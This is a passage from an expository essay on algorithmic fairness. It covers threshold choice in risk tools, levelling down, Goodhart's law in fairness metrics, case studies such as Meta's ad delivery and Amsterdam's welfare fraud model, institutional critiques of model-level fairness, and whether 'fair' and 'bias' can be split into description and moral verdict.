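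Developers should therefore test a model at every threshold a decision-maker could reasonably choose. They might check how well a bail tool works for Black defendants at thresholds from 25% to 50% and then leave the choice of threshold to the court. The developers still have to decide which thresholds are reasonable and how to weigh false alarms against misses when comparing performance, so they make some moral choices, though fewer than if they were aiming at outcomes.

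Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti (2025), in *Evidence Without Injustice*, object that predictive justice misses a moral difference between two policing tools. One sends patrols to areas with a record of crime, and the other uses cameras spread evenly over the city to find crimes in progress. Both send more police to minority neighbourhoods and expose innocent residents there to more stops, but the tool based on past crime seems less fair. Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti explain this by asking whether the evidence would still be informative in a society without the existing injustice. Camera footage would still be informative, but past crime often would not, because segregation and poverty are part of why crime is concentrated where it is. They recommend more caution when punishing or policing people on the basis of evidence that fails this test.

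Lazar and Stone could accept this, because their principle states one condition that a just model must meet and allows for others. A developer could build the new test into a system by leaving out data that fail it, but predictive justice alone would not require this.

### The levelling-down objection

Fairness constraints can make people equal by making the better-off worse off without helping anyone, which the philosopher Derek Parfit called *levelling down*. In the earlier example of two groups of 100 defendants, the first had 50 future reoffenders and the second had 20, and the tool's false positive rates were 40% and 10% respectively.

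Suppose a court must equalise these rates, so it lowers the second group's threshold until it flags 32 of the 80 non-reoffenders and 18 of the 20 reoffenders.

| Second group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | 8 of 80, or 10% | 32 of 80, or 40% |
| Reoffenders flagged | 12 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Flags that prove correct | 12 of 20, or 60% | 18 of 50, or 36% |

The false positive rates are now equal. The court catches six more reoffenders but wrongly flags 24 more people, and nobody in the first group benefits. The fall in reliability may not be a decisive objection, since Lippert-Rasmussen denies that fairness requires calibration and is open in principle to correcting unequal false positive rates afterwards. It is harder to explain why people in the first group should want this correction.

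In *Designing equitable algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) show how the same problem can arise in medicine. They used survey data on 18,000 American adults to estimate each person's risk of diabetes. Earlier research suggested that, for a typical patient, the benefits of screening outweigh drawbacks such as time off work only if the patient's risk is above 1.5%. With this threshold, doctors would screen 93% of Asian patients and 76% of white patients.

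To equalise screening rates, doctors could screen the riskiest 85% of each group. The risk threshold for screening would fall from 1.5% to about 1% for white patients and rise to about 2.5% for Asian patients. Some white patients would be tested even though the benefit to them does not justify the burden, and some Asian patients would miss a test that would be worthwhile for them. Equalising the share of diabetic patients whom doctors fail to screen has a similar effect. At the 1.5% threshold, this share is 1.7% for white patients and below 0.1% for Asian patients. Thresholds of 0.9% for white patients and 2.5% for Asian patients would make it 0.7% for both, so doctors would miss at least seven times as many diabetic Asian patients as they do at 1.5%.

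This is a strong argument against equal rates in screening, where the doctor and the patient want the same thing and every patient does best with the same threshold. It is weaker in a bail court, where setting the threshold means weighing a defendant's freedom against other people's safety. Raising the threshold for one group therefore benefits that group's defendants.

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues note that a fairness constraint can be defended as an end in itself or as a means to better outcomes. Someone who thinks it inherently wrong to treat patients differently by race may accept worse medical outcomes, but someone who wants the constraint because it helps disadvantaged people should drop it where it hurts them.

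There is also evidence that many people will pay something for equality. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues asked 144 Americans how a city should hand out free rides to court, when missing a hearing can mean jail and Black residents live farther away on average. Giving about 30% of the rides to Black residents would keep 730 people out of jail. Giving them half, in line with their share of the population, would keep 710 out. Only 19% of respondents chose the option that kept the most people out of jail, and the most popular choice was the equal split. (Who has the right to make such a choice is a separate matter.)

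Another reply is to build in a better norm. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) criticise strict equality for levelling down and propose "levelling up" with minimum rates. A court might require that at least 80% of non-reoffenders in each group go unflagged. The second group already meets this standard, at 90%. In the first group, the court would have to cut wrongful flags from 20 to 10, which helps the people the constraint was meant to help. With the same tool, however, the court would also miss more reoffenders.

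Levelling up is harder when places are scarce. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) discusses why institutions don't accept everyone if refusing people harms them. A hospital with 100 beds can't admit everyone, so raising one group's admission rate lowers another's. The paper also distinguishes levelling up from minimising the largest error suffered by any group. The latter approach treats inaccuracy as the only harm, while levelling up can also count the harm of an accurate refusal.

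Tan and colleagues use a simpler safeguard, a *no-harm* condition under which no group's error may be higher than with an ordinary model. The court's correction fails this test because it raises the number of mistakes in the second group from 16 (8 false alarms and 8 misses) to 34 (32 false alarms and 2 misses). Levelling down is therefore a good objection to requiring equality alone, but not to building norms into systems, because designers can also build in a rule against it. Predictive justice comes close to such a rule, since it never requires developers to make a model worse for one group unless another group benefits.

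### When a measure becomes a target

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy argue in *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* (2022) that fairness measures are particularly vulnerable because they are simple stand-ins for complicated ideas about what people deserve.

Suppose a bank approves 60 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women who apply for loans. The difference may be a sign that the bank underrates women. If a regulator requires equal rates, the bank can comply by studying its mistakes and finding creditworthy women it had overlooked, or by approving 15 more women at random. Many of the women approved at random may default and end up worse off than if the bank had refused them. Without the rule, equal rates would be some evidence that the bank assesses women properly, but the rule makes that evidence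 much weaker.

Something similar has happened with ads on Facebook and Instagram, which Meta owns. In 2022 Meta settled a discrimination case with the US Department of Justice by agreeing to change how it delivers housing ads. The settlement compares the share of an ad's views that go to each sex or race with the share expected from its eligible audience. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, point out that this measure counts views rather than people. If an audience is half men and half women, Meta could show an ad once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman and still meet the standard perfectly.

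Imana and colleagues ran 36 pairs of identical ads, with Meta's fairness system on for one ad in each pair and off for the other. The system did what the settlement required. In all 18 pairs that tested race, the mismatch was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. But with the system on, ads reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12.02%. In four of the six tests with an ad for a hair product, the system levelled down, showing the ad to fewer people in both of the groups compared. The ads had budgets of $20 and did not advertise housing, so the exact figures may not hold for large housing campaigns.

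The replies to this objection concern the choice of target. Imana and colleagues recommend counting the people an ad reaches instead of its views. They also tried splitting an ad's budget, which reached more people in every group than Meta's system and cost advertisers less, so fairness did not require the loss of reach. A better target can still fail in unforeseen ways, so it makes sense to monitor other figures that the system is not trying to improve.

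Zhang, Ying and Miao (2026), in *Identifying the desert decision rule to assess and achieve fairness*, propose the more radical step of training a model to predict the decision each person *deserved*. A model trained under a fairness constraint still learns to predict past decisions, which may themselves have been unfair. If the deserved decision is fair, a more accurate prediction of it is also fairer, so there is no need to trade accuracy against fairness.

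Nobody records deserved decisions, so Zhang and colleagues have to infer them. They assume that, among people with the same relevant qualifications, the deserved decision does not depend on group membership. They also assume that past unfairness only hurt the disadvantaged group or favoured the advantaged one. Finally, they need a fact about each person that helps predict the deserved decision but did not affect how unfairly the person was treated. These assumptions are hard to check, and the first depends heavily on a moral judgement about which qualifications are relevant. If discrimination has lowered a person's income, a model that counts income as a relevant qualification will produce a lower estimate of the loans that person deserves. The norm is now in the target variable instead of the constraint, and people can still dispute it.

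### How well the fixes work

The claim that fairness fixes usually level down is out of date as a general rule. Some early studies of image and text models supported it, finding that fixes lowered performance for every group or hurt the best-off group without helping the worst-off. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested eight fixes on data in tables, the usual form for loan and court records. It applied each fix to 32 tasks involving a single characteristic such as race or sex, making 256 cases. The fixes mostly moved benefits from one group to the other. The disadvantaged group received favourable results significantly more often in 64% of cases and significantly less often in only 3%, while the advantaged group received them less often in 52%.

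Chen and colleagues also tried applying the best fix only to the disadvantaged group. That group still gained, the advantaged group lost nothing, and the overall share of favourable results was only about one percentage point higher than when they applied the fix to everyone. This is promising for an institution that can approve slightly more people, but not for one with a fixed number of places. Chen and colleagues also count every favourable result as a benefit, but in 61% of the cases, the fix significantly increased the share of unqualified people in the disadvantaged group who got one. For loans, that could mean more defaults, the harm Weerts and colleagues warned about.

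Tan and colleagues compared specialised fairness fixes with ordinary models on seven public image collections, including photographs of faces and of skin disease. Many of the fixes did not reliably beat an ordinary model with carefully chosen training settings. Some older claims of success are no longer good evidence that a fix works, because they compared it with a poorly tuned ordinary model. The most dependable method was data augmentation, or training on altered versions of the pictures, which often narrowed the gaps between groups without making the model less accurate. A developer may therefore get some fairness just by training a better model, without adding a fairness constraint.

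Fixes can also stop working once a system is in use. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes a model that picked out welfare applications for investigation. The city wanted the same share of each group to be wrongly flagged, because an investigation can distress someone who has done nothing wrong. In a trial without consequences for applicants, the first model wrongly flagged 17.7% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch ones. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one.

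The city corrected this by changing how much each past case counted in training. It gave less weight to cases where a non-Western applicant had deserved investigation and more weight to cases where one had not, and did the opposite for Western applicants. In tests, the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared, but the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and everyone else grew.

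From June to August 2023 the city used the corrected model on all new applications. The bias returned in the opposite direction, and Dutch applicants were now more likely than non-Dutch ones to be wrongly flagged. Women were 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged than men. The model also led to more investigations, although the city had wanted fewer. More than half of the training cases had been marked as worth investigating, compared with about 7% of the people on welfare under the old process. A higher threshold could have reduced the number of flags. Lighthouse Reports found no similarly simple explanation for the reversed bias. The city shelved the project that November.

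## The case that fairness belongs to institutions and not to algorithms

Amsterdam could have kept looking for a lasting correction to its model, but it could also have asked whether a score was a good way to choose welfare applicants for investigation. Measuring the model's errors would not have answered that question. Some critics think fairness researchers have neglected such questions because they look for fairness in algorithms rather than in institutions.

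Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, argue that fairness is a property of social and legal systems, such as employment and criminal justice, not of the tools used within them. On this view, calling a model fair on its own is a category error, because it applies the property to the wrong kind of thing. This is a claim about how to assess fairness, and it contradicts Hedden, who thinks that a predictive algorithm has its own standard of fairness.

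### Five errors of abstraction

Programmers manage complicated problems by abstraction, describing a component by its inputs and outputs and ignoring everything else. Selbst and colleagues identify five ways this goes wrong when the goal is fairness.

The *framing trap* is to model too little of the system. Suppose a risk tool recommends detention for 30 of the 100 defendants in each of two groups, and the vendor promises equal treatment. If a judge overrules the tool for ten of the flagged people in one group and two in the other, the court detains 20 people from the first group and 28 from the second. The vendor's promise holds for the tool's recommendations but not for the court's decisions, which determine who is detained.

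The *portability trap* is reusing a solution in a setting it does not suit. When software screens job applications, wrongly passing someone wastes an interview, while wrongly rejecting someone ends that person's chance at the job. A designer might therefore equalise the rate of wrongful rejections across groups. In a bail court, the same module would equalise the share of reoffenders it misses, but would do nothing about the people it wrongly flags, who may go to jail.

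The *formalism trap* is mistaking a formula for the whole of a concept. Researchers have built a measure of bias from the 80% rule, an American guideline that compares an employer's selection rates for different groups. A firm that hires 50% of the men who apply and 35% of the women fails the rule, because the women's rate is 70% of the men's. In law, however, failing the rule does not settle the case. The employer can reply that its hiring test is job-related and necessary for the business, and the applicant can answer that the employer refused an equally effective test that discriminates less.

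The *ripple effect trap* is overlooking how a tool changes the institution that adopts it. A sentencing judge may want to rehabilitate the offender, deter other people, punish in proportion to the crime and confine a dangerous person. A risk score is relevant only to the last aim. Green and Hu (2018) warn in *The Myth in the Methodology* that judges may then give that aim more weight, which would change sentencing policy without any public debate.

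The *solutionism trap* is to assume that the answer must involve technology. A county that wants fewer people in jail before trial could presume release for everyone charged with a nonviolent crime, and would need no risk scores for those defendants.

These errors show that a good model is not enough for a fair result, but they don't rule out that a model can itself be unfair.

### What comparisons between groups leave out

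The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote a textbook on fairness in machine learning, came to doubt the field's main question. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025), he argues that even if ProPublica had found no racial gap in COMPAS, jailing people for crimes they have not yet committed would still be controversial. Perhaps the state should treat people as responsible agents who may choose to obey the law, and perhaps it also owes them a real chance to understand and dispute its reasons. A defendant can object on either ground without comparing their treatment with anyone else's.

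Fazelpour and Lipton (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, give the example of a judge who denies parole to everyone, regardless of the facts of each case. The judge treats every group alike and has the same error rates for each, but prisoners who deserved parole still suffer an injustice.

Accuracy can be overlooked in the same way. By ProPublica's counts, COMPAS misclassified 36% of Black defendants and 33% of white defendants. The gap is small, but the tool misclassified about a third of defendants overall. Green and Hu consider high error rates in both groups a concern in themselves.

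Vendors of hiring software advertise that their products have passed bias audits. Software that ranked applicants at random could also pass, because these audits compare groups and do not check whether the scores predict good work. Narayanan describes a test of a video interview tool called Retorio, which gave the same video a much higher score after testers digitally added a bookshelf or a pair of glasses. Employers mostly use such tools for low-paid jobs in shops and call centres, so the indignity of performing for a machine falls on people with low incomes. Auditing one system at a time would not reveal this pattern.

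Group comparisons can also take the institution's aim for granted. Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic Bias and Racial Inequality*, imagines a company that promotes whoever will add most to its profits. Its algorithm passes over two Black employees because it predicts one will have children and the other will care for elderly relatives, leaving them less time for work outside regular hours. An economist testifies that this is not discrimination, since the algorithm maximises profit as intended. Kasy objects that most definitions of fairness rest on the same assumption, and proposes judging decisions by their effect on people's welfare, giving more weight to those who are worse off. The objection applies more to predictive parity than to statistical parity, which compares groups' results whether or not equality is profitable.

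Research by Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson suggests how much a non-comparative question can matter. They asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various lengths of time in jail. According to Narayanan, they concluded that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify detention, and that no existing tool can identify people who pose such a risk. The economists who put norms in the decision could accept this as an argument for a very high threshold. But if no tool's score can justify detention, courts have no use for these tools in deciding whom to detain, even if their errors are equal across groups.

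### Measuring the distance from an ideal world

Green and Hu point out that the theorems about conflicting measures rule out a perfect balance between three statistics, and that calling this an impossibility of fairness confuses the statistics with fairness itself. They worry that people will conclude that every choice is equally good. They think the theorems show that there are no easy answers but leave open whether there are right ones.

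Fazelpour and Lipton trace the problem to a method political philosophers call ideal theory. An ideal theorist describes a perfectly just society and judges the actual one by how far it falls short. A non-ideal theorist starts from an injustice that people complain about, looks for its causes and asks who should deal with them. Researchers who use fairness measures are doing ideal theory on a small scale, since they imagine a world in which some rate is equal for every group, measure the gap in the real world and train a model to shrink it.

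A gap between groups does not by itself show what caused it. At American universities, the gap between Asian and white students and the gap between white and Black students both violate statistical parity. The first exists despite past discrimination against Asian Americans, while discrimination helped produce the second. Under a measure that ignores this history, the two gaps are the same problem.

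Closing a gap without knowing its cause can do harm. Lipton and other colleagues had studied admissions to a graduate programme in computer science, using a method that could not consider gender but had to favour men and women equally. It did this by favouring applicants in subfields that attract more women, such as human-computer interaction. Women who applied to work on machine learning, which attracts fewer women, were worse off than before. The overall numbers improved, but the method discouraged women from entering the fields with the fewest women.

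A gap also does not show who is responsible for it. If bad schools leave some applicants less qualified, it is unclear how much an employer should do to compensate. Fazelpour and Lipton interpret the impossibility theorems in a similar way. A court controls its own predictions, but many other people and institutions helped produce the difference in base rates, so the court cannot remove every disparity by itself. They still think fairness measures are useful for finding disparities that deserve investigation.

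### Formal and substantive fairness

In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, Green (2022) turns these criticisms into a method. *Formal* fairness is judged on one decision in isolation and requires treating like cases alike. *Substantive* fairness also depends on how people came to be in different positions and how the decision will affect them.

Suppose again that 50 of 100 defendants in one group and 20 of 100 in another will reoffend, and that a perfect risk tool flags exactly those people. The tool makes no errors in either group, but if the court detains everyone the tool flags, it will jail two and a half times as many people from the first group as from the second. Green argues that in the United States, discrimination has created conditions that put Black people at higher risk of committing crimes. Detention would then punish Black communities for an injustice they had already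 suffered, and the tool's accuracy would make this look fair.

Green proposes three steps. Reformers should first find out whether a social hierarchy lies behind the difference between groups, and whether the decision makes that hierarchy worse. They should then look for changes that could reduce the difference in risk before the decision, such as better schooling or housing, or make the consequences of a high risk less harmful after it. They should wait until then to ask whether an algorithm would help, and the useful one may not be a risk tool. Some American states, for example, use software to speed up the clearing of old criminal records.

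This widens the options to compare. Narayanan cites work by Juan Carlos Perdomo showing that, under certain conditions, an agency does more good by spending money on helping more people than by spending it on better predictions of who needs help most.

It is less clear that Green has avoided the impossibility result. As long as base rates differ, the measures still conflict, and a judge with cases to decide now has to choose between them. Reforms to what happens before the decision would reduce the conflict by bringing the base rates closer together, but they could take decades. Reforms to what happens afterward would leave the conflict in place but reduce the harm from a wrong choice. Green also accepts that the ordinary measures are appropriate where neither the difference between groups nor the decision reflects a social hierarchy. This would make little sense if an algorithm could never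 be fair or unfair.

### The same score for jail and for help

Reforms after the decision test the position most clearly. The earlier tool, for example, flags 60% of reoffenders in each group, and 60% of the people it flags reoffend.

| | Group with base rate 50% | Group with base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| All flags | 50 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Would not reoffend, but flagged | 20 of 50, or 40% | 8 of 80, or 10% |
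| Would reoffend, but not flagged | 20 of 50, or 40% | 8 of 20, or 40% |

If a flag leads to jail, the people with the strongest complaint are those who would not have reoffended. They are four times as likely to go to jail if they belong to the first group.

Now suppose that a flag leads to an offer of housing, treatment or job training, which the defendant can refuse. Someone who would have stayed out of trouble anyway loses nothing by receiving the offer. The people with a complaint are those who reoffend after the court failed to offer them help, and they make up the same share of reoffenders in both groups. (With the real COMPAS figures the shares would differ, because the tool missed more white reoffenders.)

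The tool still uses the same data and flags the same people, but an inequality that looked like a serious injustice has become harmless because the court now responds to risk with support. Green reports that several American programmes already do this, and that they have improved defendants' well-being and reduced reoffending.

The economists could say that the example proves their point, since the prediction stayed the same and only the decision changed. But they usually treat the possible actions as fixed and ask where to put the threshold, and moving the threshold between jail and release cannot add the option of offering housing.

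The new purpose may also require a new model. Narayanan compares two students who are equally likely to drop out of college, one because the work is too hard and the other to run a start-up. Counselling would help the first much more. Similarly, the people running a support programme with few places need to know how much it would help each defendant, and the risk of reoffending is a poor measure of that.

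Success would also make the old model less accurate. If support prevents a third of the new offences among the people flagged in the first group, 20 of the 50 will reoffend instead of 30, and only 40% of the flags will be correct. Green and Hu raise a similar problem with tools trained on past records, which would keep overestimating the risk of Black defendants after reforms had reduced it. So an institution can change how its score affects people without changing the algorithm, but may then have good reasons to replace it.

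### Two tools in one police force

The position is harder to defend when the institution stays the same and only the algorithm changes, as with the two policing tools that Loi and colleagues compared, one guided by past crime and the other by cameras. The tools are hard to distinguish using the usual theories of fairness. Even if the police required stronger evidence from the crime records until the two tools had equal false positive rates, the records would still seem a less fair basis for sending patrols. The legal scholar Deborah Hellman objects to decisions that compound an earlier injustice, but her objection applies to both tools because patrols sent by either would do so.

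The institution does not explain the difference between the two tools either, because the same police force sends the same patrols to the same places. Loi and colleagues attribute the difference to the evidence each tool uses, since crime records, unlike camera footage, are often predictive because of injustice. This partly supports the institutional view, because nobody could discover the difference from the tools' error rates. It also counts against the strongest version of that view, because replacing the tool that uses crime records with the one that uses camera footage would make policing less unfair without any other reform.

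Loi and colleagues give different advice when the records are used to help people. In their view, the injustice that calls for caution in sending patrols is an additional reason to use the same records to decide where to put street lighting or fund mediation. Similarly, unstable housing might predict that a patient will miss follow-up appointments. A hospital could use that prediction to refuse the patient a scarce treatment or to arrange transport, and the injustice behind the prediction is a reason to arrange transport.

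### What the position can absorb

A developer whose model has to be ready next month can still get some practical advice from Selbst and colleagues. They recommend going through the five errors in reverse order, starting with whether to build anything. If the answer is yes, or if the law requires a tool, developers can run a pilot to see how judges react, state which decisions a fairness guarantee covers, and give defence lawyers a way to contest a score. This advice is useful, but a developer cannot use it to choose between two finished models when one wrongly flags fewer people and the other misses fewer reoffenders. Defenders of the position have to take a standard for that choice from somewhere else, such as predictive justice.

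A vendor can also too easily blame society for a bad product. Narayanan acknowledges that attention to models has sometimes worked. Amazon scrapped a recruiting tool that was biased against women, and a British police force changed a risk tool after criticism that it flagged too many people from poor neighbourhoods. Critics often reply that small repairs delay deeper reform, but Narayanan admits that this is hard to test. Someone who thinks fairness belongs to institutions can accept these repairs if they claim only that nobody can certify a model as fair without examining its use, but not if they insist that models are never unfair.

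Defenders of the position also worry that engineers will bypass democratic choice, so this worry is the easiest to accommodate. Narayanan calls fairness research "a back door for values" because it turns political disputes about redistribution into technical problems. In 2016, an investigation found that white residents were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live where Amazon offered free same-day delivery. How much of that gap Amazon should close depends on how far a company must make up for a country's past, and Narayanan thinks the public, not scholars, should settle this.

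But democratic choice may not produce the results these critics hope for. Narayanan notes that redistribution is unpopular in the United States, and Selbst and colleagues imagine a new local government that takes a tool meant to reduce jailing and uses it to keep more people in jail. To call that unfair, one needs a view of justice that does not depend on who won the election. Green offers such a view, that institutions should not maintain social hierarchies, but concedes that people will disagree about which inequalities are unjust and what counts as proof of a hierarchy.

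## Whether "fair" can be split into a description and a moral verdict

People who disagree about which inequalities are unjust can still agree on the figures in an audit. Both sides of the COMPAS dispute could accept that, among defendants with no new arrest, the tool had flagged 45% of the Black defendants and 23% of the white ones. Calling that gap unfair adds a moral judgment to the figures.

If "fair" combines a neutral description of how people are treated with a separate expression of approval, engineers could measure the treatment and leave a court or the public to decide whether to approve of it. Some philosophers deny that moral words can be split this way. If they are right about "fair", engineers cannot measure fairness until somebody has taken a moral view.

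### Words that describe and evaluate

Calling a punishment bad expresses disapproval but tells us almost nothing else about it, while calling it cruel also tells us more about what the punishment is like. Philosophers call concepts such as *bad* and *right* thin, and concepts such as *cruel* and *brave* thick.

The terms come from the philosopher Bernard Williams, who held that our use of thick concepts depends on what the world is like and also guides our actions. *Williams on Ethics, Knowledge, and Reflection* gives the example of infidelity. Accusing someone of infidelity usually implies a reason against what they did, but the accuser has to withdraw the accusation if the person never broke an agreement. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*, Williams considers this enough to refute the simplest oppositions between fact and value. He does not think that our use of very general concepts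 such as *right* depends on the world in the same way.

Putnam (2004), in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays*, makes a similar case using the word "cruel". A historian can use it to describe a king whose subjects rebelled, and a parent can use it to criticise a teacher. Putnam argues that nobody can state the descriptive part of its meaning without using "cruel" or a synonym. "Causing great pain" is not equivalent, because surgeons caused great pain before anaesthetics and were not normally being cruel. Someone who corrupts a gifted young person to ruin their talent may also be extremely cruel, even if the victim feels no obvious pain.

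### The outsider who cannot go on

In 1981 the philosopher John McDowell gave the best-known argument against splitting such concepts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* sets it out in two premises. The first is that if a concept combines an attitude with a neutral description that covers exactly the right cases, an outsider could learn to apply it from the description alone, without understanding why anyone has the attitude. The second is that an outsider could not do this, so the concept does not split that way.

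In *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Considerations*, Croom defends McDowell and discusses an imaginary tribe invented by the philosopher Allan Gibbard. The tribe calls killing an outsider in the face of danger "gopa" and glories in it. A visitor appalled by these killings could still predict what the tribe would call gopa. Croom denies that real moral concepts work like this. If courage were simply strength and determination in the face of conflict, it would be courageous to slap crying babies in a hospital to read in peace. Adding "and not foolish" to the description does not help, because deciding what is foolish requires an evaluation.

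The same difficulty arises with "unfair". An auditor who doesn't understand a community's moral views might try to learn the word from examples. People call the COMPAS error rates unfair, and also the exam software that wrongly flags darker-skinned students far more often than lighter-skinned ones. The auditor might conclude that a tool is unfair if the false positive rates of two groups differ by at least five percentage points. Under this rule, Hedden's coin predictions are unfair because the rates are 30% and 40%, even though nobody has been wronged. The rule also doesn't count a judge who refuses parole to everyone as unfair.

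The auditor could add that the stakes must be serious and that one group must have a history of oppression. But to recognise oppression or tell which stakes are serious, the auditor would need much of the moral understanding they lacked.

### Replies from those who would split it

Philosophers who think thick concepts can be split often use an analysis like the one in *Disentangling the Thick Concept Argument*. On this analysis, "that is unfair" means roughly "that has features A, B and C, and I disapprove of it because of them".

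R. M. Hare, who held a view of this kind, admitted that we rarely have a neutral word for the descriptive part. He thought we could still convey it, for instance by putting "rude" in scare quotes. In one of his examples, a boy hits a classmate for spitting in his face. The teacher tells the boy that this was rude, and he later says to the classmate with a grin, "I will grant you that, it was rude." Hare took this to show that a person can accept the description without the condemnation. Putnam replies that the boy might think rudeness has something wrong with it but is sometimes justified. People can talk about fairness in the same way. Hedden thinks designers sometimes ought to change an algorithm that is already fair, but this does not make "fair" a neutral word for him.

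Simon Blackburn argued that we need to separate the description from the verdict to criticise other people's values. His example is men who call adult women "cute" and admire them for seeming childlike and unthreatening. To object, we have to identify what the men are responding to and deny that it is admirable. A critic of colour-blind hiring may similarly want to identify what its supporters call fair and reject their approval of it. But the critic only needs to know roughly what the supporters have in mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people who think thick concepts cannot be split can allow for that.

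Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka's reply matters more for engineers. They take "distributively just" to mean that a distribution is good and that it has certain features *as a distribution* that make any distribution good. The term does not specify those features. The concept then has separate parts, but an outsider still cannot apply it without knowing which features make a distribution good. McDowell's argument therefore shows at most that no neutral description covers the same cases as a thick concept, not that the concept cannot be split.

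Engineers who want to measure fairness without taking a moral view need a description of it that is separate from the moral verdict. If Elstein and Hurka's analysis also fits "fair", the concept can be split this way, but engineers would learn from the descriptive part only that fairness has something to do with how benefits and burdens are distributed.

Pekka Väyrynen goes further and denies that evaluation is part of what thick words mean. In his view, speakers usually take the evaluation for granted, and it becomes an issue only when somebody objects. A person who sees nothing good in sexual restraint can still agree that someone is, in a neutral sense, chaste.

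Väyrynen has another explanation for the outsider's failure, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Additional Debates about Thick Concepts and Their Significance*. Whether an experience counts as painful may depend on its intensity or duration, and the context determines how much each matters. It may also be impossible to say what all pains have in common without using the concept of pain. None of this makes "painful" a moral word. An outsider might have trouble with "fair" for the same reason, since medical need matters in a hospital and skill matters in a job interview. This is a good reply for many thick words but less convincing for "fair", because whether need or ability to pay should decide who gets a hospital bed is itself a moral question, unlike whether a long, dull ache is painful.

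Surveys have not settled who is right. People tend to find it odd to say that taking the last piece of cake is selfish but not bad in any way. This might mean that the evaluation is part of the meaning of "selfish", but Väyrynen can point to less direct ways of withholding the evaluation that sound more acceptable. Some surveys also suggest that it is easier to cancel the praise in words like "friendly" than the criticism in words like "rude". If the same is true of "fair" and "unfair", a vendor who calls a tool fair is less committed to a moral verdict than a critic who calls it unfair.

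### Whether "fair" is thick at all

"Fair" is not a standard example of a thick concept. Samuel Scheffler listed it with *just* and *impartial* among concepts that are hard to classify as thick or thin, because they have less descriptive content than *cruel* and more than *good*.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's account of justice suggests why. As *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains, Hart distinguished a constant part, "Treat like cases alike", from a varying standard for deciding which cases are alike. Suppose a system fines every driver who exceeds the speed limit the same amount, including one who was rushing to see a sick relative in hospital. Whether it treated like cases alike depends on whether the reason for speeding should count, which the constant part does not specify.

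If "fair" is thick in this modest way, its descriptive part excludes some complaints, such as that a tool is slow, but doesn't determine which rates an auditor should compare. If "fair" is instead a thin term of approval for how people are treated, it has no descriptive part to measure, and error rates can only be reasons for or against the approval. On both accounts, someone has to supply a moral standard before a figure can count as a measure of fairness.

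A group of specialists can avoid this by giving the word a technical meaning. A fair coin lands heads half the time, and calling a coin unfair is not a moral criticism. In economics, according to *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021), "fair value" often means an estimate of what a good would sell for. Hare noticed that even "good" can become a technical term, as when sewage manuals describe a good effluent. A vendor could define "fair" as having equal false positive rates, and anyone could then check whether a tool was fair in that sense. But the definition would give a court no reason to use the tool without a further argument that equal false positive rates matter morally.

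Technical meanings of "fair" cause trouble when people from different fields work together. In *This Thing Called Fairness*, Mulligan, Kroll and colleagues (2019) argue that there is no single natural conception of fairness and that scholars in different disciplines use the word for different things. They think the COMPAS dispute was so bitter partly because people were unclear about how they were assessing fairness. Clearer definitions would have helped, but they would not have ended the dispute, because ProPublica and Northpointe could each have named their measure precisely and still disagreed about which one a defendant was entitled to.

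Social scientists often measure things they cannot observe directly, such as how good a teacher is, by choosing observable signs and testing whether those signs are suitable. In *Measurement and Fairness* (2021), Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach recommend the same approach to fairness, but they call it an essentially contested concept, meaning that people can share the concept and still disagree about what it requires. They conclude that arguments over fairness formulas are really about what fairness is, although they seem to be about how to measure it.

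### Two senses of "bias"

"Bias" causes similar confusion because it has an established technical sense as well as a moral one. Edenberg and Wood (2023), in *Disambiguating Algorithmic Bias*, describe uses ranging from a neutral departure from some standard to an injustice caused by prejudice or discrimination.

In statistics, an estimate is biased if it is systematically too high or too low. The Gradient's *What does it really mean for an algorithm to be biased?* points out that this depends on what the estimate is supposed to measure. Suppose 20 of 100 people in each of two neighbourhoods commit an offence, and the police arrest 15 of the offenders in the first neighbourhood and 5 in the second. A model that gives everyone in the first neighbourhood a risk of 15% and everyone in the second a risk of 5% is correct about arrests. As an estimate of offending, it is too low by 5 percentage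 points in the first and 15 in the second, and it makes the first neighbourhood look three times as dangerous, though both have the same rate of offending. One can establish all this without any moral premise.

The model is biased in the moral sense if it wrongs someone. The statistical and moral senses often apply together, since a court that relied on these scores might jail more people from the first neighbourhood for no good reason. But either can apply without the other. If nobody used the scores, they would still be biased as estimates of offending, though many people would see no injustice. A perfect prediction has no statistical bias, but Green would object to jailing people because of it if oppression had raised their risk of offending.

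The way a model represents words can also be biased for one purpose and accurate for another. The Gradient discusses word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers so that words used in similar ways end up close together. In one study, male names were closer to words about careers, and female names to words about the family. A scholar tracing how novelists have written about men and women would want to keep this pattern. But an employer who judged applicants' professionalism by closeness to career words would rate women lower because of their names.

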